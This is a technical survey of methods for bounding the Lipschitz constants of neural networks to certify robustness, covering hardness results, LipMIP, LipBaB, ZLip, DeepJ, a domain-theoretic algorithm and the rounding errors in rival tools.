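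Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a ReLU network's global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean changes is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the constant is hard when changes are measured by their largest coordinate or by the sum of their absolute values. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, has no sub-exponential algorithm. If the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant, for any fixed $c > 0$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The result is asymptotic, but for a sense of scale, $d^{0.9}$ is about 500 when $d$ is 1,000.

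The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge, and even approximating the size of the largest one is extremely hard. The network has one input per vertex, which its first layer clips to the range from $-1$ to 1, and one later unit per vertex, which switches on only if the vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbors are close to $-1$. Two neighboring vertices can't both have their units on, so the vertices whose units are on always form an independent set. The output weights ensure that each of these units adds exactly 1 to the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries.

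In a graph with vertices A, B and C and edges A–B and B–C, the units for A and C contribute $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0)$ and $(0, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to the gradient when they are on. These add up to $(\tfrac12, -1, \tfrac12)$, whose absolute values sum to 2, the size of the independent set {A, C}. An algorithm that could approximate $L$ for such networks could also approximate the size of the largest independent set.

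Jordan and Dimakis add that deciding whether some gradient reaches a given norm is NP-complete, while deciding whether a given number is a valid Lipschitz bound is coNP-complete. To prove that $L$ is at least 10, one input where the gradient has norm 10 is enough, and one run of backpropagation can check it. A certificate needs a proof that $L$ is at most 10, and unless NP = coNP, some networks have no short proof of such an upper bound.

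The theorem rules out a fast method whose bounds are close for every network, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard. The networks in the proof encode graphs and were not trained on data, and the proof takes the whole input space as the region. In a ball so small that only ten units are undecided, there are at most 1,024 activation patterns to check, however large the network. A method's accuracy on trained networks therefore has to be measured experimentally.

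### LipMIP

LipMIP finds the steepest gradient by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Such problems can take exponential time to solve, but commercial solvers such as Gurobi, which Jordan and Dimakis used, are often much faster.

The program describes both the forward pass through the network and backpropagation, using three operations. An affine operation multiplies by weights and adds biases, and is already linear. A conditional operation determines whether a unit is on. If the unit's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, and $a$ is a variable that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are

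$$l(1-a) \le z \le u\,a .$$

With $a = 1$ they allow only $z \ge 0$, and with $a = 0$ only $z \le 0$. At $z = 0$ both values are possible, as Clarke's definition requires. (This is the standard form. The inequalities printed in the paper's appendix would exclude some inputs that a unit can really receive.) A switch operation multiplies a number $w$ by $a$. If $w$ lies between $p$ and $q$, the result $y$ satisfies

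$$p\,a \le y \le q\,a, \qquad w - q(1-a) \le y \le w - p(1-a),$$

which forces $y = w$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$.

The switch $a$ turns a unit's input into its output in the forward pass, and in the backward pass it lets the gradient through if the unit is on and blocks it otherwise. Because both passes use the same $a$, the solver can only choose activation patterns that some input in the region produces. Absolute values need no new operation, since $|v| = \text{ReLU}(v) + \text{ReLU}(-v)$. The ranges $l$, $u$, $p$ and $q$ come from the interval calculation in Fast-Lip.

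A solver for such problems keeps an upper bound on the values of all solutions it has not yet ruled out, and lowers this bound as it works. If it stops early, the current bound is still an upper bound on $L$. Jordan and Dimakis also tested a much faster variant, LipLP, which lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1.

The two undecided units from the discussion of Fast-Lip contribute $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ to the gradient. For these units, Fast-Lip gives 6, LipLP gives 5, and LipMIP gives the exact value, 4. LipLP's value is too high because its relaxed constraints also loosen the absolute values. With both units on, the gradient is $(2,2)$, but LipLP can count each entry as 2.5.

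### How far off the other methods were

Jordan and Dimakis compared eight methods on two kinds of small network. The first kind had 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units and two outputs, and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. They trained 20 of these networks and used 20 balls of radius 0.1 as the regions for each. The second kind had 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units. It used artificial data, and the region was the whole unit cube. The table gives each method's average error in $L$ when changes are measured by their largest coordinate. Negative errors are underestimates.

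| Method | Result | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, artificial data | Time, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% | 0.30 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% | 1.8 s |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% | 0.001 s |
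| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 20.6 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| SeqLip | estimate | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% | 0.02 s |
| Layer product | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% | under 0.001 s |

CLEVER's errors support Goodfellow's objection. On the MNIST networks, it used 512,000 random gradients and a fitted curve, but its estimate was only slightly closer to the exact $L$ than the largest of 1,000 gradients. An $L$ that is 37% too small makes the radius from the formula 59% too large. On the artificial data, CLEVER overestimated $L$ instead, so a user could not correct for the error without knowing its direction.

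Fast-Lip did well on the small balls, considering it took two milliseconds. Over the whole unit cube, where far more units can be undecided, its bound was almost five times the true constant, and LipLP's was hardly better.

The table is unfair to LipSDP and SeqLip. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, uses semidefinite programming to bound the global constant for Euclidean changes. Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the results of both methods by $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for the MNIST networks, to compare them with the others. This conversion is valid but can add a large error.

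The factor of 28 distorts the results even more when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values. For the MNIST networks and balls of radius 0.1, the reported error of LipSDP is 16,147%. According to the appendix, this figure includes the factor. No conversion is necessary here, because the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its Euclidean length. Without the factor, the error would be about 480%. Fast-Lip and LipLP were both 43% too high, and CLEVER was 38% too low. LipMIP needed only 4.6 seconds.

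Stopping LipMIP early saved much time only when the guarantee was loose. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units, the exact computation took 363 seconds on average. Stopping once the solver could guarantee an answer within 10% took 356 seconds, and stopping at a guarantee within 100% took 133. On artificial data, the corresponding times were 60, 51 and 15 seconds.

Classifiers with many classes take longer to analyze because each input needs one constant per rival class. For networks with 100 classes, computing the constants separately took 98 seconds per input, while a single program covering all rivals took 6. The single program returned an average of 350, compared with 72 for the separate computations, and Jordan and Dimakis describe its bound as 4.5 times looser. But a version that searched only the real score differences also returned 350, so this appears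 to be the constant of the steepest rival. By the definition printed in the paper, 72 is the constant of the least steep rival. The single program's real disadvantage is that it can't pair each rival's margin with that rival's own constant.

### What training does to L

For small networks, an exact method can determine whether training lowers $L$ or only makes the network easier to analyze. Fast-Lip's certificates left this question open. Jordan and Dimakis trained a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 units on 256 artificial points and computed $L$ over the unit square every 25 passes through the data.

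$L$ rose during training under every regularization method tested, and adversarial training kept it lowest. Penalizing the squares of the weights gave a larger $L$ than using no regularization, although such penalties reduce the weights and hence usually the layer product. The experiment used one architecture and one artificial dataset, so it shows that smaller weights do not always make a network less steep, but not that the penalty usually increases $L$.

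The errors of the faster methods also grew during training. A method that looks accurate on an untrained network may therefore be much less accurate after training. In further tests, the Lipschitz constants increased only slightly with width but roughly exponentially with depth.

### LipBaB: splitting the region

Bhowmick and colleagues computed the exact constant in 2021 without a mixed-integer program. Their algorithm, LipBaB, starts with an interval bound like Fast-Lip's for the whole region. It then picks an undecided unit and splits the region in two, so that the unit is on in one part and off in the other. Each part gets its own interval bound, which can't be larger than before because one fewer unit is undecided. LipBaB continues with the part that has the largest bound. When that part has no undecided units left, the network is linear there, so the bound is exact, and no other part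 can exceed it because their bounds are no larger.

With the two units that contribute $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, the first bound is 6. Splitting on the first unit gives a bound of 5 where it is on and 4 where it is off. LipBaB then splits the part where the first unit is on and finds the gradients $(3,-1)$ and $(2,2)$, both with norm 4. It can stop there with the exact answer, 4, because the bound on the part where the first unit is off is no higher.

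To split a region, LipBaB needs the unit's input as a linear function of the network's input. This function is only available once all units in earlier layers are decided, so LipBaB works from the first layer to the last. After each split, a linear programming solver checks whether any input satisfies the constraints, and LipBaB discards the empty parts. Because the solver has finite tolerance, it can occasionally accept an impossible activation pattern, but Bhowmick and colleagues say this can only make the result too large.

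LipMIP works only with norms that linear constraints can express, which excludes the Euclidean norm. LipBaB works with any $p$-norm because it only has to evaluate the norm of a matrix. It can also compute the global constant by starting with every unit undecided.

The largest network in the experiments had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and three outputs, and the region was a cube with sides of 0.1. With changes measured by Euclidean distance, LipBaB produced a first upper bound of 139.8 in 0.2 seconds. After 19 seconds the bound had fallen to 30.7, which was guaranteed to be at most twice the true value. LipBaB computed the exact constant, 19.5, in 79 seconds. If the network has $n$ linear pieces in the region, LipBaB creates at most $2n - 1$ subproblems, but $n$ can grow exponentially with the number of units. Bhowmick and colleagues did not run LipMIP on the same networks,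 so their results don't show which program is faster.

### ZLip: keeping track of shared uncertainty

Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, gave up exactness to handle larger networks. Their new method, ZLip, computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They designed it for generative models, which turn a short list of numbers into an image and so have hundreds or thousands of outputs.

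ZLip replaces the boxes of Fast-Lip with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each quantity as a center plus multiples of shared variables that range from $-1$ to 1, so it captures dependence between quantities that a box ignores. ZLip passes one zonotope forward through the network to identify which units are undecided, and another backward to bound the gradients.

The network that served to explain RecurJac shows the benefit. The slopes of its output with respect to units $a$ and $b$ are always equal, but separate intervals lose this link and gave a bound of 5 instead of 3. A zonotope records both slopes as $2 + t$, with the same $t$ between $-1$ and 1. Because $a$ is undecided, ZLip has to multiply its slope by an unknown factor between 0 and 1. It can enclose the product as $\tfrac12(2+t) + e$, where the error $e$ is at most 1.5 in size. The input weights are 2 for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$, so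 the slope with respect to the input is

$$2\big(\tfrac12(2+t) + e\big) - (2+t) = 2e .$$

The terms with $t$ cancel, and the bound is 3, which is exact.

ZLip's last step is to find the largest norm of any point in a zonotope. When the norm is the sum of absolute values, this is NP-hard in general, so ZLip uses a linear relaxation. Jordan and Dimakis show how to solve the relaxation in time proportional to the size of the zonotope's description. For the two units with contributions $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, the relaxation gives 5, the same value as LipLP.

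The first comparison used networks with two inputs and layers of 100 units. ZLip gave the smallest guaranteed bounds up to about eight hidden layers. At nine layers, LipSDP gave smaller bounds but took about a thousand times as long. LipMIP, which computes the Lipschitz constant exactly, ran up to 100 times faster when it started from ZLip's ranges instead of intervals.

For the generative models, Jordan and Dimakis measured the change in the input by the largest change to any single coordinate, and the change in the output by the sum of the changes to all pixels. On one convolutional model of MNIST digits, ZLip's bound averaged 875, against 35,800 for Fast-Lip. If every input coordinate moves by up to 0.05, the radius they used, ZLip's bound limits the total change to the picture to about 44, while Fast-Lip's limits it to 1,790. Fast-Lip's limit is uninformative because the picture has 784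 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so its total change can never exceed 784.

On a larger model, DCGAN, neither bound was useful at this radius. ZLip's bound was 434,000, about 50 times smaller than Fast-Lip's, but it still allows a total change of 21,700 in a picture that can change by at most 1,568. Nobody knows the true constants of these models, so it is unclear how much of the bounds' size is due to steep networks and how much to loose estimates.

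### Dual numbers: values and derivatives together

All these programs measure changes to the network's input directly. Fog changes every pixel of a camera's image at once, and the change depends on a single number, the fog's density. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, bounded how quickly a network's output changes with such a number. Their program, DeepJ, covers haze, contrast, rotation and combinations of them.

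DeepJ is based on dual numbers, which have the form $a + b\varepsilon$, where $a$ is a value and $b$ its derivative. Their arithmetic follows the rules of calculus. For example, multiplying $a + b\varepsilon$ by $c + d\varepsilon$ gives $ac + (ad + bc)\varepsilon$, where the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is the derivative given by the product rule. Laurel and colleagues replaced $a$ and $b$ with intervals, so one pass through the program encloses both the values and the generalized gradients over a whole region. An appendix to *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (2022) proves that the interval computed for each operation, such as addition or multiplication, contains Clarke's set.

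Their example changes the contrast of a picture by an amount $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.1. A pixel with value 0.95 becomes

$$\max\Big(0, \min\Big(1,\ \frac{0.95 - 0.5\alpha}{1 - \alpha}\Big)\Big).$$

DeepJ starts with $\alpha = [0, 0.1] + [1,1]\varepsilon$, since the derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to itself is 1. The fraction becomes $[0.9, 1.05] + [0.4, 0.62]\varepsilon$. Its true derivative lies between 0.45 and 0.56, so the computed interval is a little too wide. The interval for the value extends above 1, where the minimum would cap the value and make the slope zero. DeepJ therefore widens the derivative to $[0, 0.62]$, much as Fast-Lip includes zero for an undecided ReLU. It then carries the pixel's intervals through the network to the outputs in the same way.

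This forward order is efficient for one or two parameters because it needs only one pass per parameter. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with more than 62,000 units, the median times were at most 15 seconds for haze and contrast, and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. The local constants were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from a baseline that multiplied the network's global constant by the steepness of the perturbation. DeepJ can also account for rounding errors, but then takes 2.8 to 4.1 times as long.

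Such a certificate covers only the images that the perturbation can produce. It shows that no fog up to a certain density changes the decision, but it gives no lower bound on the minimal adversarial perturbation, because an adversary who can change pixels individually is not limited to fog.

DeepJ's bounds were also far from exact on larger networks, for the same reason as Fast-Lip's. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation*, replaced the intervals with zonotopes and obtained Lipschitz bounds up to 11,850 times more precise than those of the best interval-based tool. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, improved on zonotopes by a factor of up to 2,750 on their largest convolutional network. Their program, Pasado, is still not exact. Both factors are the largest improvements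 reported, not typical ones.

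## The domain-theoretic method of 2022

Most programs for bounding $L$ handle only one kind of network. LipMIP and LipBaB need ReLUs, while Hein and Andriushchenko's formula needs a smooth activation. Their correctness proofs also assume exact real arithmetic, which computers do not normally perform. Zhou and colleagues wanted a single mathematical setting that covers both differentiable and ReLU networks, and in which an algorithm is correct by construction. They build the algorithm only from operations that provably enclose the true result, so its final answer does too, even with rounding errors.

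They found this setting in domain theory, the branch of mathematics behind Edalat's L-derivative. In *Continuous Domains for Function Spaces Using Spectral Compactification*, Farjudian and Jung (2024) trace its use for problems of calculus to Edalat's work on dynamical systems. Other researchers later applied domain theory to exact computation with real numbers and to differential equations, among other things.

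### Enclosures, limits and Scott continuity

A computer cannot store most real numbers exactly, but it can store an interval that contains the number. The interval $[3, 4]$ gives some information about $\pi$, and $[3.14, 3.15]$ gives more. Domain theory orders sets by how much information they give, so a smaller set counts as higher in the order:

$$A \sqsubseteq B \quad\text{means}\quad A \supseteq B .$$

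The whole space, which gives no information, is at the bottom of the order, and the single points are at the top. A sequence of ever smaller enclosures has a limit in this order, which is the intersection of all its members. For example, the limit of $[3,4]$, $[3.1, 3.2]$, $[3.14, 3.15]$ and so on is the single number $\pi$.

Now let $F$ be an operation that takes a set and returns a set. It is Scott continuous if it meets two conditions. More information about the input must never give less information about the output, and $F$ must preserve limits. For nested closed boxes $B_1 \supseteq B_2 \supseteq \dots$, the second condition is

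$$F\Big(\bigcap_k B_k\Big) = \bigcap_k F(B_k).$$

In practice, a program can work with enclosures alone. If it narrows the input enclosure enough, its output comes as close as desired to the value at the exact input.

The equation can fail for the slope of ReLU. On the interval $[-1/k, 1/k]$ the slope takes both values, 0 and 1, so its enclosure is $[0, 1]$ for every $k$, and the intersection of these enclosures is also $[0, 1]$. The equation therefore holds if the slope at zero is Clarke's value, $[0, 1]$, but fails if it is set to 0, as in PyTorch.

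The generalized gradient of any Lipschitz function at a point includes every slope that persists arbitrarily close to that point. A smooth network has a single gradient at each point and a ReLU network sometimes has a larger set, but the map from inputs to sets of gradients is Scott continuous for both, so one theory can cover them.

### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Zhou and colleagues first apply the theory to the classifier's decisions, without using derivatives. They call an operation on sets robust if a slight enlargement of the input set enlarges the output set only slightly, and they show that this property is equivalent to Scott continuity.

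An ordinary classifier fails the test. Suppose it has one input and returns "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" from 0.5 upward. Any interval with 0.5 in its interior contains inputs of both classes, so the output set is {cat, dog}. The output set stays the same as the intervals shrink to the point 0.5, but at 0.5 itself the classifier returns only "dog". If the classifier returned "cat" at 0.5 instead, the output there would still be a single class rather than {cat, dog}.

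The input region is connected, meaning it is all in one piece, and the classes are separate points, so any continuous function that assigns a single class to each input must be constant. A Scott continuous classifier that is not constant must therefore be multivalued at its decision boundaries, where it returns every class tied for the highest score. In the example, it returns {cat, dog} at 0.5.

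Allowing ties makes any classifier with continuous scores globally robust, however close its boundary lies to a given image. Global robustness therefore differs from local robustness and gives no distance from the image to the boundary, so Zhou and colleagues use the gradient to get one.

### From convex sets to boxes

The L-derivative at a point can be a convex set of almost any shape, which is awkward to store. If ten units of a ReLU network switch at the same point, the set can have 1,024 corners, one for each on-off combination. Zhou and colleagues replace the set with a box that has one interval for each network input, so a network with ten inputs needs only 20 numbers.

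Their example of what this can cost is the Euclidean norm in two dimensions,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} .$$

The graph of $f(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ is a cone with its tip at zero. Away from the tip, the gradient has length 1 and points directly away from zero. The gradient takes every direction arbitrarily close to the tip, so the generalized gradient there is the unit disc. The smallest box around the disc is the square $[-1,1]\times[-1,1]$, whose corners are not gradients of $f$ at any point. If changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of absolute values. This norm is at most about 1.41 on the disc but reaches 2 at the corners of the square, so a certificate based on the square would be about 29% smaller than one based on the disc.

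In return, the chain rule becomes simpler. Clarke's version requires the convex hull of all sums that combine an element from each of several convex sets. With boxes, let $[\alpha_k]$ be the interval for the slope of the outer function in its $k$-th argument, and let $[\zeta_{k,i}]$ be the interval for the slope of the $k$-th inner function in input $i$. The interval for the slope of the composite function in input $i$ is then

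$$\sum_{k=1}^m [\alpha_k]\,[\zeta_{k,i}] .$$

This is ordinary matrix multiplication with intervals in place of numbers. The product of two intervals is the smallest interval that contains every product of their members, so $[0,1]$ times $[-2,3]$ is $[-2,3]$. The result is already an interval, so no convex hull is needed.

For a continuously differentiable network, Zhou and colleagues prove that the method gives the exact gradient at a single point, because each interval then contains just one number and interval arithmetic becomes ordinary arithmetic. On a larger box the result may be too wide, but the excess disappears as the box shrinks to a point. For example, we can smooth the zero network, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, by replacing each ReLU with $\log(1+e^x)$. The slope of each unit is then $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which increases with $x$. On $[-1, 1]$ it lies between 0.269 and 0.731,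 so the chain rule encloses the difference of the two slopes in $[-0.462, 0.462]$. The result is $[-0.05, 0.05]$ on $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and $[-0.005, 0.005]$ on $[-0.01, 0.01]$, while the true slope is zero everywhere. In the original network with ReLUs, the result at zero remains $[-1,1]$ however small the box is.

The corresponding theorem for ReLU networks therefore requires the network to be in general position, which excludes cases like the zero network. Jordan and Dimakis had shown that the chain rule gives exactly the generalized gradient under this condition, so combining the layers loses no precision at a single point.

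Putting a box around the exact set can still make the bound looser. The two undecided units that contribute $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$ to the gradient switch along different lines, so a network consisting of them is in general position. When changes are measured by their largest coordinate, the box at the point where the lines cross gives a dual norm of 6 instead of 4, as Fast-Lip does. Neither the box nor Fast-Lip loosens the bound if changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values.

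### The algorithm

The algorithm computes an interval that contains the largest dual norm of the gradient over a region. It works on networks with one output, which Zhou and colleagues call regressors. A score difference $g_j$ is such a network, since subtracting one row of output weights from another leaves a single row. A classifier with ten classes would need nine runs, one for each rival class.

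The starting region is a box, for example all images in which no pixel differs from the given one by more than $R$. The algorithm begins with this one box and repeats the following steps:

1. For each box on the list, enclose the input to every unit, then the slope of every unit, then the gradient by the chain rule, and finally the gradient's dual norm. The result is an interval $[l_B, u_B]$ for each box $B$.
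2. Take the largest of the lower ends and the largest of the upper ends. The maximum over the whole region lies between these two numbers.
3. Discard every box whose upper end is below the largest lower end, because the maximum cannot be there.
4. Stop if the two numbers are as close together as the user wants, or if the number of iterations or boxes has reached a set limit.
5. Otherwise, bisect each remaining box in every dimension and return to step 1 with the smaller boxes.

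Step 2 is valid because the norm in each box $B$ is never below its lower end $l_B$, so the maximum over the region is at least the largest of these lower ends. The maximum also occurs in some box on the list, so it cannot exceed that box's upper end.

For example, suppose the score difference is $g(x) = 2 - 4x - 6\max(0, x - 0.6)$ on the region $[0, 1]$. The unit switches at 0.6, so it is undecided on the whole region, and the size of the slope lies in $[4, 10]$. The first bisection gives two boxes. On $[0, 0.5]$ the unit is off and the slope has size exactly 4, but on $[0.5, 1]$ the unit is still undecided, so the overall interval remains $[4, 10]$. The second bisection produces the box $[0.75, 1]$, where the unit is always on and the slope has size exactly 10. Both ends of the overall interval are now 10, and the algorithm stops with the exact constant.

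### A run on the two-unit network

Zhou and colleagues show a run of the algorithm on the small random network whose two units nearly cancel when both are on. The region surrounds the point where the two units' switching lines cross. The gradient norm is largest, at 0.3227, in the narrow wedge where only the first unit is on.

| Stage | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.3227 |
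| After one bisection | 0.0411 | 0.3227 |
| After five bisections | 0.3227 | 0.3227 |

The upper end is correct from the start because the intervals for the gradient's two entries match those Fast-Lip gives near the crossing, where its bound is exact.

The lower end starts at 0 because both intervals contain zero. It rises when a box fits inside the region of one activation pattern, where the gradient is constant and the two ends of the box's interval are equal. The first bisection cuts the square into quarters. Both switching lines run steeply from the lower left to the upper right, and neither crosses the upper left quarter. Both units are on there, so the norm is exactly 0.0411, which becomes the largest lower end. In the lower right quarter both units are off, so the upper end is 0. This is below 0.0411, so the algorithm can discard that quarter.

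The lower end can reach 0.3227 only once a box fits inside the wedge. The wedge is too narrow near its tip, at the crossing, to hold a box of the current size. It is wider farther out but soon leaves the region. The algorithm therefore has to bisect several times before a box fits, and in the published run one fits by the fifth bisection.

The certificate depends on the upper end, so anyone who needs one could have stopped at once. With a margin of 0.01, the upper end gives a radius of 0.031 at every stage, provided the region extends that far. The later bisections do not increase this radius; they only show that the upper end, 0.3227, is the true constant. The lower end is unsafe to use this way, because after one bisection it would give a radius of 0.24, nearly eight times too large.

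### Soundness, completeness and computability

Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that the true maximum always lies in the interval it returns. The proof follows the steps of the calculation. The interval for each unit's input contains every value that the input takes in the box, the interval for its slope contains the generalized gradient at each of those values, and the chain rule for boxes preserves this enclosure from layer to layer. Bisection covers the same region with smaller boxes, and a discarded box cannot contain the maximum. The interval is therefore correct at every iteration, even if a limit on time or memory stops the run early. Their program uses interval arithmetic of adjustable precision and rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so rounding can only widen the interval.

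For the algorithm to also be complete, the two ends must converge to the true maximum. For continuously differentiable networks, this follows from Scott continuity. As boxes shrink to a point, their intervals shrink to the single value at that point. Because the region is closed and bounded, there is a box size below which every interval is narrower than a given tolerance. Bisection eventually reaches that size, and then the largest lower end and the largest upper end differ by no more than the tolerance.

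A ReLU network needs a different argument, since any box containing the crossing of the two-unit network has the interval $[0, 0.3227]$. The lower end therefore has to come from another box. The steepest gradient belongs to some linear piece of the network. If that piece extends into the interior of the region, a small enough box fits inside it, and the lower end of that box's interval is exactly the norm of the gradient. The upper end has to come down to the same value at the switching points, and general position matters for this step.

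Zhou and colleagues claim completeness for all ReLU networks in general position. This claim is too strong when the gradient is enclosed in boxes and input changes are measured by their largest coordinate. For two units that contribute $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,3)$, a well-placed input box gives a lower bound of 4, but some input box always contains the crossing and gives an upper bound of 6. The algorithm would therefore end with $[4, 6]$ however long it ran. The interval is correct and the certificate valid, but the certified radius is a third smaller than the exact constant allows. Completeness also requires that the gradient box at a switching point have no larger dual norm than the generalized gradient inside it. The two-unit network from the published run satisfies this condition.

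Both proofs treat the weights and the region as exactly known real numbers, but the computability theorem concerns what a machine can do with finite information. A weight such as $\sqrt 2$ has infinitely many digits, so a program can only receive it as a sequence of narrowing intervals. In domain theory, such inputs are handled with a basis, a collection of simple elements whose limits give all the others. For boxes, the basis can be the boxes with rational end points. There are countably many of these, so a program can list them, and it can compare any two. A domain with a suitable list of this kind is called effectively given.

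An operation between two such domains is computable if a program can turn ever better simple approximations of the input into ever better simple approximations of the output. Zhou and colleagues show that their analysis is computable in this sense. Each step, from evaluating a unit to taking the largest endpoint over a finite list of boxes, is computable and Scott continuous, and combining such steps preserves both properties. The theorem does not bound the running time.

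### The cost of bisecting every input

Bisecting a box in every dimension produces $2^n$ smaller boxes for a network with $n$ inputs. Ten inputs give 1,024 boxes, but the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit give about $10^{236}$, which makes even the first bisection impossible. Zhou and colleagues say this limits the method to networks with about ten inputs.

Even with ten inputs, the method depends on discarding boxes early. Otherwise, five bisections like those in the published run would produce $2^{50}$ boxes, about a quadrillion, compared with 1,024 for two inputs. Bisecting one dimension at a time would not avoid the problem, because halving every side of a box would then take ten rounds, each doubling the number of boxes.

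The size of the network matters much less. In the experiments, the running time grew almost linearly with both depth and width. Adding layers or units requires more interval arithmetic for each box, but it does not change how many pieces a bisection cuts a box into.

LipBaB has the opposite strengths. Each of its splits produces only two parts regardless of the number of inputs, but the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units. Unlike LipBaB, the domain-theoretic algorithm can also handle smooth activations such as tanh, because it needs only enclosures of the activation and its slope.

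### Recurrent networks and infinite-dimensional spaces

The 2022 algorithm covers only feedforward networks, in which information passes through each layer once. Zhou and colleagues name recurrent networks as the next step. These process a sequence, such as a sentence or a series of measurements, one element at a time, and use the result from each element when processing the next.

Farjudian, who wrote the 2022 work with three co-authors, later studied the underlying theory on other kinds of spaces. The domains used for neural networks are easy to construct because a network's input is a finite list of numbers, and spaces of such lists have good topological properties. Farjudian and Jung study spaces without these properties, including many infinite-dimensional ones that arise with partial differential equations. On such a space, the usual collection of set-valued functions has no basis of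 simple elements, so the standard way of proving computability does not work.

Their solution is to embed the space in a larger, better-behaved one. A program can still compute on the original space, while the proofs of computability use the larger one. A pair of maps translates functions between the two. Farjudian had already used such a substitute to analyze the robustness of systems whose state spaces lack the usual properties. So far, the approach has mainly been used to solve differential equations in discrete time steps, as the Euler and Runge-Kutta methods do.

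## Rounding errors found by the validated computation

The proofs that Fast-Lip, LipMIP and ZLip never return too small an $L$ assume exact arithmetic, but the programs round almost every number they compute. Zhou and colleagues wrote lipDT, which also bounds the rounding errors, and used it to check the other three. On one small network, all three had returned an $L$ almost eight times too small.

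### How a sound method becomes unsound

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of binary digits. Single precision (32 bits) keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps about sixteen. The gap between neighboring numbers grows with their magnitude. In single precision, the gap is about $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ between 0.25 and 0.5, and about $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ between 4 and 8.

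The mildest failure affects only the last digit. If the margin is 2 and $L$ is 3, the certified radius is 2/3. A program that keeps three decimal digits rounds this up to 0.667, so a change of size 0.6669 is inside the stated radius but may overturn the decision.

Rounding causes much larger errors when it changes which units are on. If a unit's true input is $10^{-8}$ but the computed one is $-10^{-8}$, the program leaves out the unit's entire contribution to the gradient. In the two-unit network from the discussion of generalized gradients, turning off the second unit this way changes the gradient norm from 0.0411 to 0.3227, a factor of about eight.

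Interval arithmetic with outward rounding prevents both failures. The program replaces each number with an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. In the first example, it would compute the radius as $[0.666, 0.667]$ and certify 0.666. In the second, the interval for the unit's input would contain zero, so the program would give the unit the slope $[0, 1]$, which includes the slopes on both sides of zero.

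lipDT uses MPFI, an interval library that lets the user choose the precision. With the precision set to 10, MPFI encloses the number $e$ in $[2.718281828,\ 2.718281829]$. Low precision makes the intervals wider but never wrong. Zhou and colleagues give the example of adding $[-2^{-2n}, 2^{-2n}]$ to zero with a bit size of $n$, which widens the interval to $[-2^{-n}, 2^{-n}]$. For $n = 10$, an uncertainty of about a millionth grows to about a thousandth, and a larger bit size removes the problem. The extra work takes time, as it did for DeepJ.

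### The two-unit network near its switching point

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a box of radius $10^{-7}$ around the point where both units of this network switch. All four activation patterns occur in the box, so the true $L$ is 0.3227 when changes are measured by their largest coordinate. The last column of the table compares each result with the gradients calculated earlier from the printed weights.

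| Program | Result | Matching gradient |
|---|---|---|
| lipDT | 0.3227 | first unit on, sum of absolute values |
| CLEVER | 0.2816 | second unit on, sum of absolute values |
| SeqLip | 0.2130 | second unit on, Euclidean length |
| LipMIP, ZLip, Fast-Lip | 0.0411 | both units on, sum of absolute values |

Every result is the norm of the gradient for a single activation pattern, so the programs other than lipDT missed the pattern with the largest norm. This is a known risk for CLEVER, which only samples. In theory, LipMIP, ZLip and Fast-Lip consider every pattern that can occur in the box.

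SeqLip's result is not comparable with the others because SeqLip bounds the global Lipschitz constant for Euclidean changes. That constant is 0.237 for this network, and SeqLip's result is about 10% too low. The box's tiny size cannot have caused this error, because SeqLip ignores the box. SeqLip's search over on-off settings is a more likely cause.

### How much the first experiment shows

The box is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ wide and centered near $(-4.832, -7.364)$. Neighboring single-precision numbers there are more than $4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so a program working in single precision cannot represent the box.

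There is good evidence that the rival programs worked in single precision. Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP and ZLip on PyTorch, according to their code page, *LipMIP + ZLip* (2020), and PyTorch's documentation page *torch.set_default_dtype* lists single precision as the default. All the results that Zhou and colleagues print for the rival programs are also exact single-precision numbers.

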